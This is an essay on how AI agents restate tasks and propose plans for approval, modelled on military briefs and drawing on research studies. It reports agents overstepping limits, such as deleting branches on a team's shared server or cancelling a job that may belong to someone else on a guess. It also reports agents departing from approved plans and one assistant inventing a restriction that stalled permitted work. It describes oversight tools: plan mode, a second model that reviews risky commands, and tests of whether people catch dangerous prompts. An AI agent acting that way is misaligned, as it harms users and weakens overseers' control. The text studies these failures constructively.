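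The exercise ran twice, with mostly different people. The researchers measured how well participants told true statements from false ones, on a scale where guessing scores zero. The first group averaged 1.35 and the second 0.49, or roughly 75 and 60 percent correct for someone with no leaning towards either answer. The two groups' confidence didn't differ significantly.

The second group had better communication software, and the researchers had expected it to do better. But the two groups had different commanders, and only 18 percent of those who answered the question in the second group reported experience of peacekeeping or similar operations, compared with 67 percent in the first. The comparison therefore can't show what caused the gap, though it does show that a group can do much worse at recognising what its commander wants without feeling any less sure.

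Researchers still treated the basic problem as unsolved the following year. In the foreword to *Command Intent*, a collection edited by Stouffer and Farley (2008), Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann ask how commanders know whether others have interpreted their intent correctly, and whether intent can be measured at all. It wouldn't be very hard to test Shattuck's method more directly. Researchers could have all the company commanders in several battalions brief their plans back, ask a random half of them "what if" questions as well, and then give everyone a new situation report that nobody had discussed.

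## AI agents that restate a task before acting

People who give a task to an AI agent have much the same problem as the lieutenant colonel. They write a sentence or two, and the agent fills in whatever they left out. The captain needed an afternoon to turn an order into a plan, which gave him time to find her mistakes, but an agent can start changing files a few seconds after misreading a request.

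If the agent replies "Got it, I'll take care of that", the user learns as little as the lieutenant colonel would from "Understood, sir". A useful restatement covers:

- the goal, meaning what the agent will change
- the purpose, meaning why the user seems to want it
- the scope, such as which files, accounts or machines the agent will work on
- what the agent must not touch
- the assumptions it has made where the request was vague or silent
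- what will count as finished, in terms the user can check

The goal and purpose match the task and purpose in a confirmation brief. The things to leave alone partly replace the description of neighbouring units, because an agent can easily damage something that belongs to somebody else. The Army's list has no item for assumptions, though the captain volunteered one when she said she would plan to be ready before 06:00.

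### Two requests that went wrong

The AI company Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's programming agent, includes two examples adapted from that log.

In one example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. Programmers keep copies of branches on their own computers, and a shared server holds copies for the whole team. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

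To expose this error, the agent would have had to describe what it was really about to do. With some invented details, it could have written:

> You want a shorter list of branches so that current work is easier to find. I'll delete 23 branches from the team's shared server, all with names starting "2024". I won't touch the main branch or anything on your own computer. I'm assuming that "old" means started in 2024, and that nobody else still needs these branches. I'll be finished when none of them appears in the server's list.

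A user who meant their own copies would see "shared server" and correct the agent. A user who did mean the server might still object that a colleague is using one of the 23 branches. If the agent had written "I'll clean up the old branches in your project", both users would have said yes without noticing these problems.

In the other example, a user said "cancel my job". A job here is a program running on a cluster, a group of computers that many people share. The agent looked through the cluster's jobs, chose the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. The job could have been someone else's. A restatement might have read:

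> You want to stop a job, probably because you no longer need its results. I'll cancel job 4417, "train-large-v2", and leave every other job running. I chose it because its name most closely matches the project we've been discussing. I haven't checked who started it. I'll be finished when 4417 has stopped, and any results it hasn't saved will be lost.

The job number may mean nothing to the user, but they will easily notice the agent's statement that it hasn't checked the owner. Having to write that statement might also prompt the agent to look up the owner.

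The agent couldn't have written either restatement straight after the request, because it first had to find the 23 branches or job 4417. An agent should therefore usually restate the task after it has inspected the system and before it changes anything. This is later than an officer's confirmation brief, but the inspection may take only seconds.

### Rephrasing for the model and restating for the user

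Language models can also benefit from rephrasing a request even when nobody checks the rephrasing. *Rephrase and Respond* (Deng et al., 2023) reports that models answered more accurately when told to rephrase and expand a question first. For instance, a model asked whether someone was born in an "even month" can first spell out that this means an even-numbered month.

This technique helps when the model already has the information it needs to work out the meaning, but it can't supply information that only the user has. An agent might privately restate "clean up old branches" as "delete the 2024 branches from the shared server", which is clearer but still wrong if the user meant different branches. The user can correct the mistake in time only if the agent shows the restatement and waits for a reply before acting. If the agent carries on without waiting, the user may not see the mistake until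 the branches have been deleted.

### Restating, asking and assuming

An agent doesn't have to restate every task. It can ask a question about the part it is unsure of, or state an assumption and carry on. For "cancel my job", the choices compare like this:

| Approach | What the agent might write | What has to go right | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate and wait | "I'll cancel job 4417, which I picked by its name. Is that right?" | The user reads it closely enough to spot an error | An interruption even when the request was clear |
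| Ask a question | "Two jobs are running under your name. Which one?" | The agent notices that it doesn't know | An interruption, and possibly a wasted one |
| Assume and proceed | "I'm assuming you mean job 4417 and cancelling it now." | The assumption is right, or the user can undo the action | Nothing if the agent is right, a lost job if it is wrong |

Relying on an agent to ask questions has the same weakness as ending an order with "Any questions?", because an agent that is confident about job 4417 won't ask about it. A restatement can expose a guess that the agent doesn't recognise as one, as long as the restatement includes it.

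It makes sense for an agent to act on an assumption when a mistake would do little harm. If a user asks for a chart and doesn't mention colours, the agent should pick some and say so, but it shouldn't delete things based on an assumption.

Developers give their models similar advice. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, encouraged clarifying questions in a live conversation but discouraged them when another program would read the output. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 warned that waiting for a human can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It suggested that Claude find a way to ask while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. It also said that a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action, which is the point both agents in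 Anthropic's examples had reached.

### Do agents notice that something is missing?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real reports of software problems. A language model wrote a shortened version of each report that left out much of the detail. Agents then received either the full or the shortened report at random, and could question a simulated user, another language model that had the full text. An ideal agent would ask about every shortened report and none of the full ones.

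The researchers also varied the instructions, telling the agent in the neutral version that it could ask questions if anything was unclear, and in the strongest that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Neutral: asked about shortened / full reports | Strongest: asked about shortened / full reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 90% / 36% |
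| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 got better at telling incomplete reports from full ones without also asking more often about the full ones. When pushed to ask, Llama asked about nearly everything, so the user couldn't tell from its questions where the gaps were. Qwen never asked, even though it was among the best in the group at programming, so skill at a task doesn't guarantee that an agent will notice what the request left out.

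These models are now old, but newer ones also differ widely in how often they ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Some of the tasks could still be solved by guessing, so the right rate is below 100 percent, but it is almost certainly above zero.

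Vague wording can make a gap in a request harder to notice. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from tasks in several ways and found that vague phrases such as "the file" could be harder for agents than missing details. Agents often made a confident wrong guess when a phrase was vague, but sometimes asked when the detail was missing. "Old branches" and "my job" are similarly vague.

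Some gaps in a request become visible only after work has begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five obstacles that the agent can overcome only by asking. In one, the agent has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the obstacles when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the written request. An agent that restates a task without first looking beyond the written request would probably miss most of these obstacles too.

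### Does asking help?

Asking usually helps if the agent asks about the right thing. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask about the shortened reports, every model solved more of them than when it worked alone, by up to 74 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate rose to 89 percent of its rate with the full reports.

Pu and colleagues also found that asking questions helped agents on tasks that involve several software tools. They counted a task as solved if the agent managed it in at least one of three tries. Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task when the request was complete, but only 39 percent when the researchers removed two pieces of information. Letting it ask questions raised that figure by 42 percentage points. The gain was only 13 points when one piece was missing.

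The results in Trinh and colleagues look much worse. Four models solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks when they had all the information, but only 5 to 39 percent when they had to ask for it. On the programming tasks, success rates fell from 67–85 percent to 1–9 percent. The test is deliberately harsh. An agent must clear every obstacle to pass, and the simulated colleague answers "irrelevant question" unless the agent asks specifically about one of them. A real colleague might well work out from a vague question what the agent needed, or mention something it hadn't asked about.

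The timing of the answer matters as well. Gulati and colleagues removed one piece of information from each task and then supplied it at a fixed point, whether or not the agent had asked. On the tool-use tasks, the share that agents solved in at least one of three tries was:

| When the agent got the information | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
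| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so "10 percent" means after the first action or two. Learning the goal at that point was almost as good as having it from the start, but learning it 30 percent of the way through gave only a quarter of the benefit. This is the best evidence here for restating the goal before acting, although the experiment involved no restating. Models that decided for themselves when to ask tended to ask too late. In the office sessions, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first halfway through.

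Gulati and colleagues also go too far in claiming that information arriving after the midpoint does more harm than none at all. Their results support this for missing data sources, but agents missing a goal did about as well when they learned it late as when they never learned it. On a set of programming tasks, telling agents about a missing rule 90 percent of the way through still raised success from 56 to 68 percent. Each column of the table is also based on only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model.

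### What extra questions cost

An agent that asks about everything takes up the user's time and may not do the task better. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) found that one agent's success rate on 700 software problems fell from 43.8 to 23.7 percent when the reports left out information. The paper also tested different ways of asking questions before the agent started work. Success often levelled off or fell as the number of questions increased. The extra answers could fill the agent's instructions with irrelevant material.

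Researchers trained a small model to ask only about things that affect success and that a user is likely to know. It asked 3.0 questions per problem, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5, and the agent solved about 37 percent of the problems with either model. A user who reports a crash can usually copy the error message, but probably can't describe the internal state of the cache manager. The same limit applies to restatements. Users can correct "I'm assuming nobody else needs these branches", but they will skim a list of ten technical assumptions they can't judge and may miss the one that matters.

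Requiring a question every time doesn't seem to work either. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) took 74 web tasks, such as finding information or sending an offer to a freelancer, and had a language model reword each request as four different people might. The agents saw only the reworded requests. When the researchers made GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, ask at least one question before acting, its average completion fell from 43.4 to 42.1 percent. In the main experiment, only 24 percent of the questions from nine models were about something the user had left out.

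When Astra had the original, complete instructions, forcing it to ask questions lowered its score on tasks that required an action from 58.3 to 47.2 percent. The simulated user had answered with constraints that weren't in the instructions. The scoring may explain some of this drop, since a real user who adds a constraint presumably wants the agent to respect it.

The same problem affects agents that stop when they should. In 11.2 percent of the cases where rewording lowered the score, the user had asked to see a draft or to finish the action personally, and the agent correctly stopped but was scored as having failed. Training an agent to do well on such a test would teach it not to wait for the user.

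### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports what happens in real use, based on about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. The most common reasons for the agent to stop were:

- to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent)
- to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21 percent)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 percent)
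- to ask for passwords or other access (12 percent)
- to get approval before acting (11 percent)

People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent). In some of those cases, they were probably giving the agent information it should have asked for.

Accounts of how often Claude Code asks for clarification differ because Anthropic makes two comparisons, which can both be true. In the body of its article, Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the opening summary, which The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints, Anthropic reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asks more than twice as often as humans interrupt it. According to the software vendor Cosmic, Claude Code asks in 16.4 percent of turns on these tasks and humans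 interrupt it in 7.1 percent, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

Anthropic takes the first comparison as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, and says that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. It also admits that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. The figures don't show whether Claude stops at the right moments, because they include the number of stops but not which ones prevented a mistake.

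### From the restatement to the action

A user who accepts an agent's good restatement assumes, like the lieutenant colonel, that the action will match it. The user has less reason to assume this, because language models produce fluent paraphrases so easily that a good one is weaker evidence of what the agent will do.

The web tasks in Li and colleagues suggest that agents often go wrong after taking in the request. The study looked at 1,230 cases in which an agent did worse with a reworded request than with the original. The lost points were due entirely to things the user never mentioned in only 17.1 percent of these cases. In 59.9 percent, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got something wrong. For example, one user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers, and the agent, which could probably have restated that request accurately, suggested pork chops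 or steak with bacon or sausage.

Restating the task might still have exposed some of those errors, because the researchers counted an agent as acting on a requirement even if it had misunderstood the requirement. But a restatement couldn't have helped an agent that knew what the user wanted and did it badly.

The gap can widen over a long task. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems as personal assistants in simulated lives lasting 60 days, where they dealt with matters such as unpaid insurance premiums. The systems succeeded in 24 to 62 percent of cases. Nearly half of the failures came after the assistant had found all the key facts in time. In 35.5 percent of the failures for which the researchers had kept the text the model was working from, the facts were still in that text before the deadline. A restatement written on the first day could likewise remain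 in the text without affecting what the assistant does.

A restatement could also do harm if it is wrong. In 18.9 percent of the failures that Zhang and colleagues classified, the main problem was a restriction the assistant had invented. After one assistant had a request rejected, it saved a note that it must wait for another record. The rejection hadn't required this, but the assistant was still waiting days later. A restatement that wrongly includes "I won't contact the insurer" could cause the same trouble for weeks. Users should therefore check the list of things the agent won't do for limits they never set, as well as for missing ones.

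Correcting a false note of this kind got assistants to ask permitted questions again. Reminders to act were less reliable, because some assistants took the next step but missed the deadline for the rest. A user who asks an agent to restate its task halfway through a long one may catch a mistaken note, but can't count on the agent to finish.

Anthropic describes a system in which a second model reviews its agent's risky commands before they run. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because these might lead it to a bad decision. It treats whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

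If the agent carefully restates the task and the user replies "yes", the second model therefore receives the "yes" without the restatement. The user would do better to type "Yes, but only the branches on my computer". A command to delete branches from the shared server then contradicts the user's reply, and the second model can block it however well the agent justifies it.

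## AI agents that propose a plan for approval

An agent can restate a request correctly and still choose a bad way to carry it out. The captain understood her mission by the afternoon, but her plan would have had the guns ready an hour late. Several makers of programming agents have therefore added a plan mode, in which the agent may read and ask questions but may not change the user's files until the user accepts its plan. Plan mode is probably the closest thing to a backbrief that most users of AI agents will encounter.

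### How plan mode works

Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026), in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, describe the procedure for Google's programming agent. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, on Claude Code, and JetBrains' *Plan Mode*, on the software company's agent Junie, describe nearly the same one:

1. The agent reads the code and anything else it needs, without changing it.
2. It asks about what it can't find out for itself. Gemini CLI can interrupt its research to offer the user a choice of designs, for example, or to ask where a hidden configuration file is.
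3. It writes a plan. Junie's plans typically cover the requirements, the technical design, the tests and the steps in order.
4. The user accepts the plan, asks for changes or drops it. Claude Code also lets the user edit the text of the plan directly, and Junie can save the plan and stop there.
5. If the user accepts, the agent leaves plan mode and starts changing files.

Each step has a counterpart in the captain's afternoon, but none of them matches exactly:

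| Plan mode | Hill 210 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads | The captain studies the ground and the enemy | The agent reads the actual files, while she has a map |
| It asks | She radios the lieutenant colonel about the 03:00 start | She has to admit a problem to her superior |
| It writes a plan | She works out a route, times and positions | She needs hours, and the agent may need minutes |
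| The user decides | The lieutenant colonel questions her and accepts the plan | He also hears the other companies' plans |
| It acts | She gives her own order, and the company rehearses and attacks | The agent usually starts at once, without a rehearsal |

When users of Claude Code accept a plan, they can either approve each edit as well or let the agent make edits without asking. Without those approvals, the plan may be the last thing they decide before seeing the result.

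Users have questioned how firmly plan mode stops an agent from acting before the user approves its plan. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) found that the agent still had access to file-editing tools during planning. As far as he could tell, only written instructions kept it from using them. According to Anthropic's current documentation, edits are blocked until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. Anthropic has probably changed the software since Ronacher examined it, but the exception matters to anyone who uses plan mode to protect something valuable.

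### Finding the gap in a plan

Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for software teams, includes a short sample plan for a web page where customers can check the status of their claims. The plan has three steps: connect to the claims data, build the page, and add it to the site's menu. Under "Risks", the plan lists the claims system's limit of 50 requests a second, which means the page must cache its data by storing recent answers for a while instead of asking for them again.

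None of the plan's three steps mentions building the cache. The plan's proof that the work is finished is a set of tests for the four possible claim states and a screenshot that matches the approved design, and the page could pass both without a working cache. The agent might well build one anyway, but a reviewer can't tell from the plan. The captain left a similar gap when she said her guns would protect Company A but didn't say by what time they would be ready.

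A reviewer could test the plan with some arithmetic, as the lieutenant colonel did. If 1,000 customers have the page open and it refreshes every ten seconds, it makes 100 requests a second, twice the limit. Storing each customer's answer for 30 seconds cuts the rate to about 33 a second, but customers may then see a status that is half a minute old. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, which is much easier before the agent builds the page.

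The lesson advises engineers to ask what the change could break, which step is riskiest, and which options the agent rejected. It also recommends revising the plan until an engineer who never saw the conversation could do the work from the plan alone. Such an engineer would probably ask where the cache was.

### Do users review the plans?

Data in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that users examine plans more critically than single actions. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3 percent of its permission prompts, which are requests to approve one action, such as running a command.

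Anthropic also tested how well people check permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) stopped it. About 17 percent stopped it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

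The testers worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than someone working on their own project. The drop over the session may also be partly because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning, and would have missed more dangerous commands at any stage. But 13.6 percent is so low that real users could catch dangerous commands at three times that rate and still miss most of them.

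The vendor didn't plant anything dangerous in a plan, so the test can't show that people check plans any better. The only evidence here that they do is the 39 percent figure, which has several weaknesses.

Anthropic published the figure about its own product, in an announcement that it was replacing most permission prompts with an automated check. The company had a commercial reason to emphasise how little attention people pay to prompts, and outsiders can't check the data.

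Plans and permission prompts also differ in how much there is to object to. Users see plans mainly for harder tasks. xAI's *Plan Mode*, the documentation for its agent, recommends the mode for unclear requirements and large restructurings, and advises users to skip it for obvious bug fixes and renaming. But most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so someone who read every prompt closely might still approve 97 percent of them.

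A rejection may also just be a request for revision. In Claude Code, users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and then tell the agent what to change. If users eventually accepted every plan, a 39 percent rejection rate would mean 39 rejections for every 61 acceptances, or about two rounds of revision for every three accepted plans. Those revisions would range from correcting serious mistakes to minor changes such as renaming a button.

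Still, someone who asks for a revision has usually read at least part of the plan, whereas a user can approve a prompt without reading any of it. The rejection rate is therefore reasonable evidence that many users pay attention to plans, though it doesn't measure how many bad plans they accept.

### Trust in plausible plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, came closer to measuring that. They had 248 people use an AI assistant, built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo, for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and booking a flight. The assistant started with a good plan for three of the tasks and a faulty plan for the other three.

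About half of the participants could edit the plans. Separately, about half could check and correct each action as the assistant carried out the plan. This made four groups, ranging from people who could only watch to people who could intervene at both stages. The researchers asked everyone whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

Participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted both the good and the faulty ones about 87 percent of the time, averaged over the three tasks.

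The clearest case was the currency task, in which the user wanted two exchanges and the plan put both in one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it never completed the task in the groups that couldn't edit the plan. Between 80 and 89 percent of people in those groups trusted the plan. To spot the fault, they had to remember the one-action rule from their tutorial, much as the lieutenant colonel needed to find out how fast soldiers climb with machine guns.

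In the study, He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as mistaken if the plan had less than full marks. But one of the faulty plans, for paying off a credit card, still produced the right result in 78 percent of the runs that nobody could influence, so trusting it wasn't foolish. Participants who trusted the plan for a trip to Japan were counted as correct because it had full marks, yet the assistant got the trip right in only 6 percent of such runs because it tended to pick an itinerary that didn't fit the request.

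Letting people edit the plans had mixed results. Some participants repaired the currency plan, which raised the success rate from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. Others damaged good plans, and success on the alarm task fell from 95 to 75 percent when the assistant then worked without supervision. A user who feels obliged to change something can make a good plan worse, as can a commander who moves a platoon without a strong reason.

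Checking the actions helped somewhat more consistently, although the improvement was statistically significant only for the trip, where success rose from 6 to 23 percent among people who couldn't edit the plan. They could see the unsuitable itinerary when the assistant chose it, but couldn't have found it by reading the plan.

GPT-3.5-turbo is now very old, and the participants could earn only a few pence for each good result. Programmers who use plan mode on their own projects know more about the work and care more about it than the participants did. But one participant left most of the plans alone because "they looked fine", and newer models write more convincing plans, so the faults that remain may be harder to see.

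### Do agents keep to their plans?

Even a user who judges a plan correctly approves only what the agent declares it will do. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) compared these declared plans with what the agents then did. They tested three language models on four standard sets of tasks: household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified).

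In the most relevant condition, the model wrote a plan and was then shown its text while choosing actions one at a time, with nothing else to make it follow the plan. Ronacher describes a similar arrangement in Claude Code in 2025, where the agent read its plan from a file after the user approved it and worked from that file.

A program then tried to match the planned steps to the agent's actions. A run counted as keeping to the plan only if the agent carried out every step that the program could check, in the declared order. The agent was free to do other things in between. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the three models:

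| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 21.5–27.4% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Websites (Mind2Web) | 28.2–44.6% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 12.1–25.4% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| Websites (WebArena) | 42.2–67.9% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

The abstract gives a narrower range of 22 to 45 percent on three of the four sets, which excludes the model that scored 12 percent on software repairs. On three of the four sets, every model departed from its plan more often than it followed it.

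Agents completed longer plans less often, partly because of the all-or-nothing standard. An agent with a 90 percent chance of keeping to each step would complete a five-step plan in order 59 percent of the time and a ten-step plan only 35 percent of the time. The agents could also take at most 24 actions, so some may have run out of actions before finishing a long plan. The decline on the household chores is so steep that the all-or-nothing standard alone probably does not explain it.

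People also disagree about what counts as keeping to a plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on 71, for a kappa of only 0.35 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. The figures of 12 and 25 percent are therefore rough, but they would have to be very far off for the true rates to be reassuring.

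### What happens when software enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also tested agents whose software made them follow the declared structure. In their headline result, one model, DeepSeek-V4, went from 48 to 92 percent success on the household chores using a method in which the model writes several plans, carries out each from a fresh start and has a judge pick the best attempt. That method is very different from holding an agent to the one plan that a user has approved.

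For the same model, success rates under each method were:

| Tasks | Plan given as text | One fixed plan, enforced | Plan revised after each step | Plan split into subgoals | Several plans tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 48% | 56% | 63% | 84% | 92% |
| Websites (Mind2Web) | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% | 6% |
| Software repairs | 36% | 37% | 40% | 44% | 40% |
| Websites (WebArena) | 47% | 37% | 39% | 54% | 58% |

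Enforcing one fixed plan helped a little on the household chores, made almost no difference to software repairs, and lowered success on WebArena by ten percentage points. The extra attempts don't fully explain the 92 percent either. When the researchers ran the agent three times without a plan and had the same kind of judge pick the best attempt, it reached only 53 percent on the household chores.

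In the same study, a second language model graded the household plans from 0 to 3, and its grades were almost unrelated to whether the agent succeeded. DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 when it received them as text, but it failed more than half the time. Most of the plans scored near the top, which makes a strong correlation hard to find. But if nearly every plan looks good, users can't rely on how a plan looks to decide whether to approve it.

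### When a departure calls for a new brief

An agent is often right to depart from its plan. It writes the plan before it has tried anything, and some of what it expects will turn out to be wrong. If the plan is to take a tomato from the fridge and the fridge is empty, the agent should look on the worktop.

Agents also tend to plan more steps than they need. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compared plans for 104 web tasks and found that a model writing in ordinary English used an average of 5.5 steps, compared with 3.0 in the human plans. About 29 percent of the model's steps matched nothing in the human plan. An agent that skips a pointless step has improved on its plan, but a strict check of the order would count the run as a failure. The paper also reports that allowing agents a single revision of a failing plan substantially raised their success.

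Not every mistake an agent makes along the way needs the user's attention. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and desktop software. The agents corrected 725 of them (52 percent) without help, often within a few steps. The share ranged from a third to two thirds across groups that used different models and, in some cases, different tasks. A user who stopped the agent at every error would interrupt many corrections already under way, but nearly half of the errors would remain if the user never stepped in.

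So an agent should be free to change how it carries out a step, but it should come back to the user before a change that would:

- affect files, accounts or people outside the plan
- do something the user can't undo
- produce a different result from the one the user accepted
- go ahead even though an assumption behind the plan has turned out to be false

Suppose the agent is building the claims page and finds that the tests belong in a different folder from the one in the plan. It can put them there and mention it at the end. But if it finds that customers can't reach the page unless it changes the login system, which every other page also uses, it should stop and present a new plan, because the user approved a new page without considering the risk of locking everyone out.

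Anthropic's lesson tells teams to update the written plan whenever the work departs from it, then check the finished change against the plan. This keeps the record accurate, but it could hide an unapproved departure. If the agent changes the login system and then adds that change to the plan, the work will match the plan. The reviewer should compare the work with the version that someone accepted, which is possible because the team keeps a log of each revision and who accepted it.

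### Should users approve plans, single actions or the result?

The case for asking users to approve plans instead of single actions depends on several premises:

1. People can give careful attention to only a small number of approvals.
2. A plan puts the most important decisions in front of the user.
3. The user can recognise a bad plan.
4. The agent will do what it planned, or ask again before an important departure.
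5. It costs less to correct a plan than to correct finished work.
6. Therefore, a user prevents more harm for the same effort by approving plans than by approving single actions.

The claim about attention is well supported, since the testers let most of the dangerous commands through and did worst after dozens of prompts. The claim that plans contain the important decisions is also plausible, because a single command to delete a file is hard to understand without the reason for it. But the level of detail matters, because "remove unused data" may be a sensible step in a plan even if the exact command the agent later uses to do it causes harm.

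The argument is weaker on whether users notice faulty plans and whether agents follow the plans they propose. The participants who couldn't edit plans distrusted the faulty ones only about 13 percent of the time, close to the share of testers who stopped the dangerous command. The two studies are too different for the similarity to mean much, but they give no reason to think that a bad plan is easier to spot than a bad command. And if agents follow their plans as loosely as Oota and colleagues found, they may do something the user didn't approve.

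The argument can still hold, because reviewing plans only has to work better than answering permission prompts for the same effort. If a user catches one bad plan in eight by reading a single page, and one bad command in eight by answering 50 prompts, reading the plan is the better use of their time. However, reviewing a plan can't catch anything the agent decides to do later, so it makes sense to keep prompts for the few actions that could do serious harm. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

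The main alternative to approving a plan is to let the agent work on a copy and then have the user review the result. Programmers already have good tools for this. An agent can work on its own branch, and the user can review the changes before merging any into the main code. Some of Anthropic's customers now do this routinely. At Nuro, for example, research agents work overnight and return finished changes for people to review by morning.

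A user who reviews the result can see what the agent did, so they don't have to trust it to follow its plan. They can also run the program. Many people who would never notice the missing cache in the plan would notice a page that stops working when 1,000 customers open it, if someone tests it with that many. In a similar approach suggested by He and colleagues, the agent first completes a simulated run, and the user then decides whether to revise the plan or the actions.

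But a finished change can be long and hard to read, and a user who is tired of reading may approve it as carelessly as they would approve a prompt. If the agent misunderstood the purpose, the whole run is wasted. JetBrains argues that adjusting a plan is much faster than reverting code that doesn't match what the user wanted.

Whether a plan is worth reading first depends on how often plans are wrong and how much is lost when a run fails. Suppose that reading the plan takes five minutes and that the user notices half of the plans that would fail. If a failed run wastes 40 minutes of the user's time, reading the plan saves time only when more than a quarter of plans would fail. If a failed run wastes 400 minutes, reading saves time when more than 2.5 percent would fail. As agents get better at short tasks, letting them try without reviewing a plan will often be quicker.

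This calculation works only if the user can throw the copy away. An agent can't take back an email, a payment or a published secret. Even in programming, a copy of the code may still be connected to the real database. The agent that deleted "old branches" was changing the whole team's shared server. For work like this, the user should approve irreversible steps before the agent takes them, and can review the rest afterwards.

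### How an agent differs from an officer

The lieutenant colonel accepts the captain's plan knowing that the captain will answer for how she carries it out. She can lose her command or her life, and her soldiers will remember what she did. An agent risks nothing comparable, so the responsibility falls on the people who built it and on the user who accepted the plan. In Anthropic's lesson, teams therefore record who approved each plan and send the riskier ones to a senior engineer.

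The user may also be less qualified than the lieutenant colonel to take on that responsibility. A person who asks an agent to build a web page may know far less about programming than the agent does. Such a user can still judge the purpose, the scope and what must not change, but has to accept the technical part of the plan mostly on trust.

Officers and agents also retain a briefing differently. The captain remembers the whole conversation, at least roughly, including the reasons for rejecting other routes. An agent can reread its instructions word for word, which she can't do on a dark hillside, but it may lose everything outside them. Claude Code has an optional setting that clears the planning conversation when the user accepts the plan. A user who said "don't touch the login system" in that conversation should check that the plan includes it.

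A captain can earn more freedom by carrying out her plans well, and her commander learns which of her estimates to doubt. The user of an AI agent has to be more careful about relying on past experience, because the company that makes the agent may replace the underlying model, and a new session may start without any record of the last one. Ten good plans are still some evidence about the eleventh, especially if the task is similar, but the user should check whether the model that wrote them is still the one in use.

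The largest practical difference is how easy it is to start again. If the lieutenant colonel rejects the captain's plan at 17:00, the captain has one hour to make another, and her company can't attack the hill twice to compare routes. An agent can write a new plan in minutes and try both plans on a copy. Users can therefore reject plans much more freely than commanders can, and they have less reason to accept a doubtful one out of respect for the work behind it. But the third plan takes as long to read as the first, and by then the user may be as inattentive as the testers were after 50 prompts.
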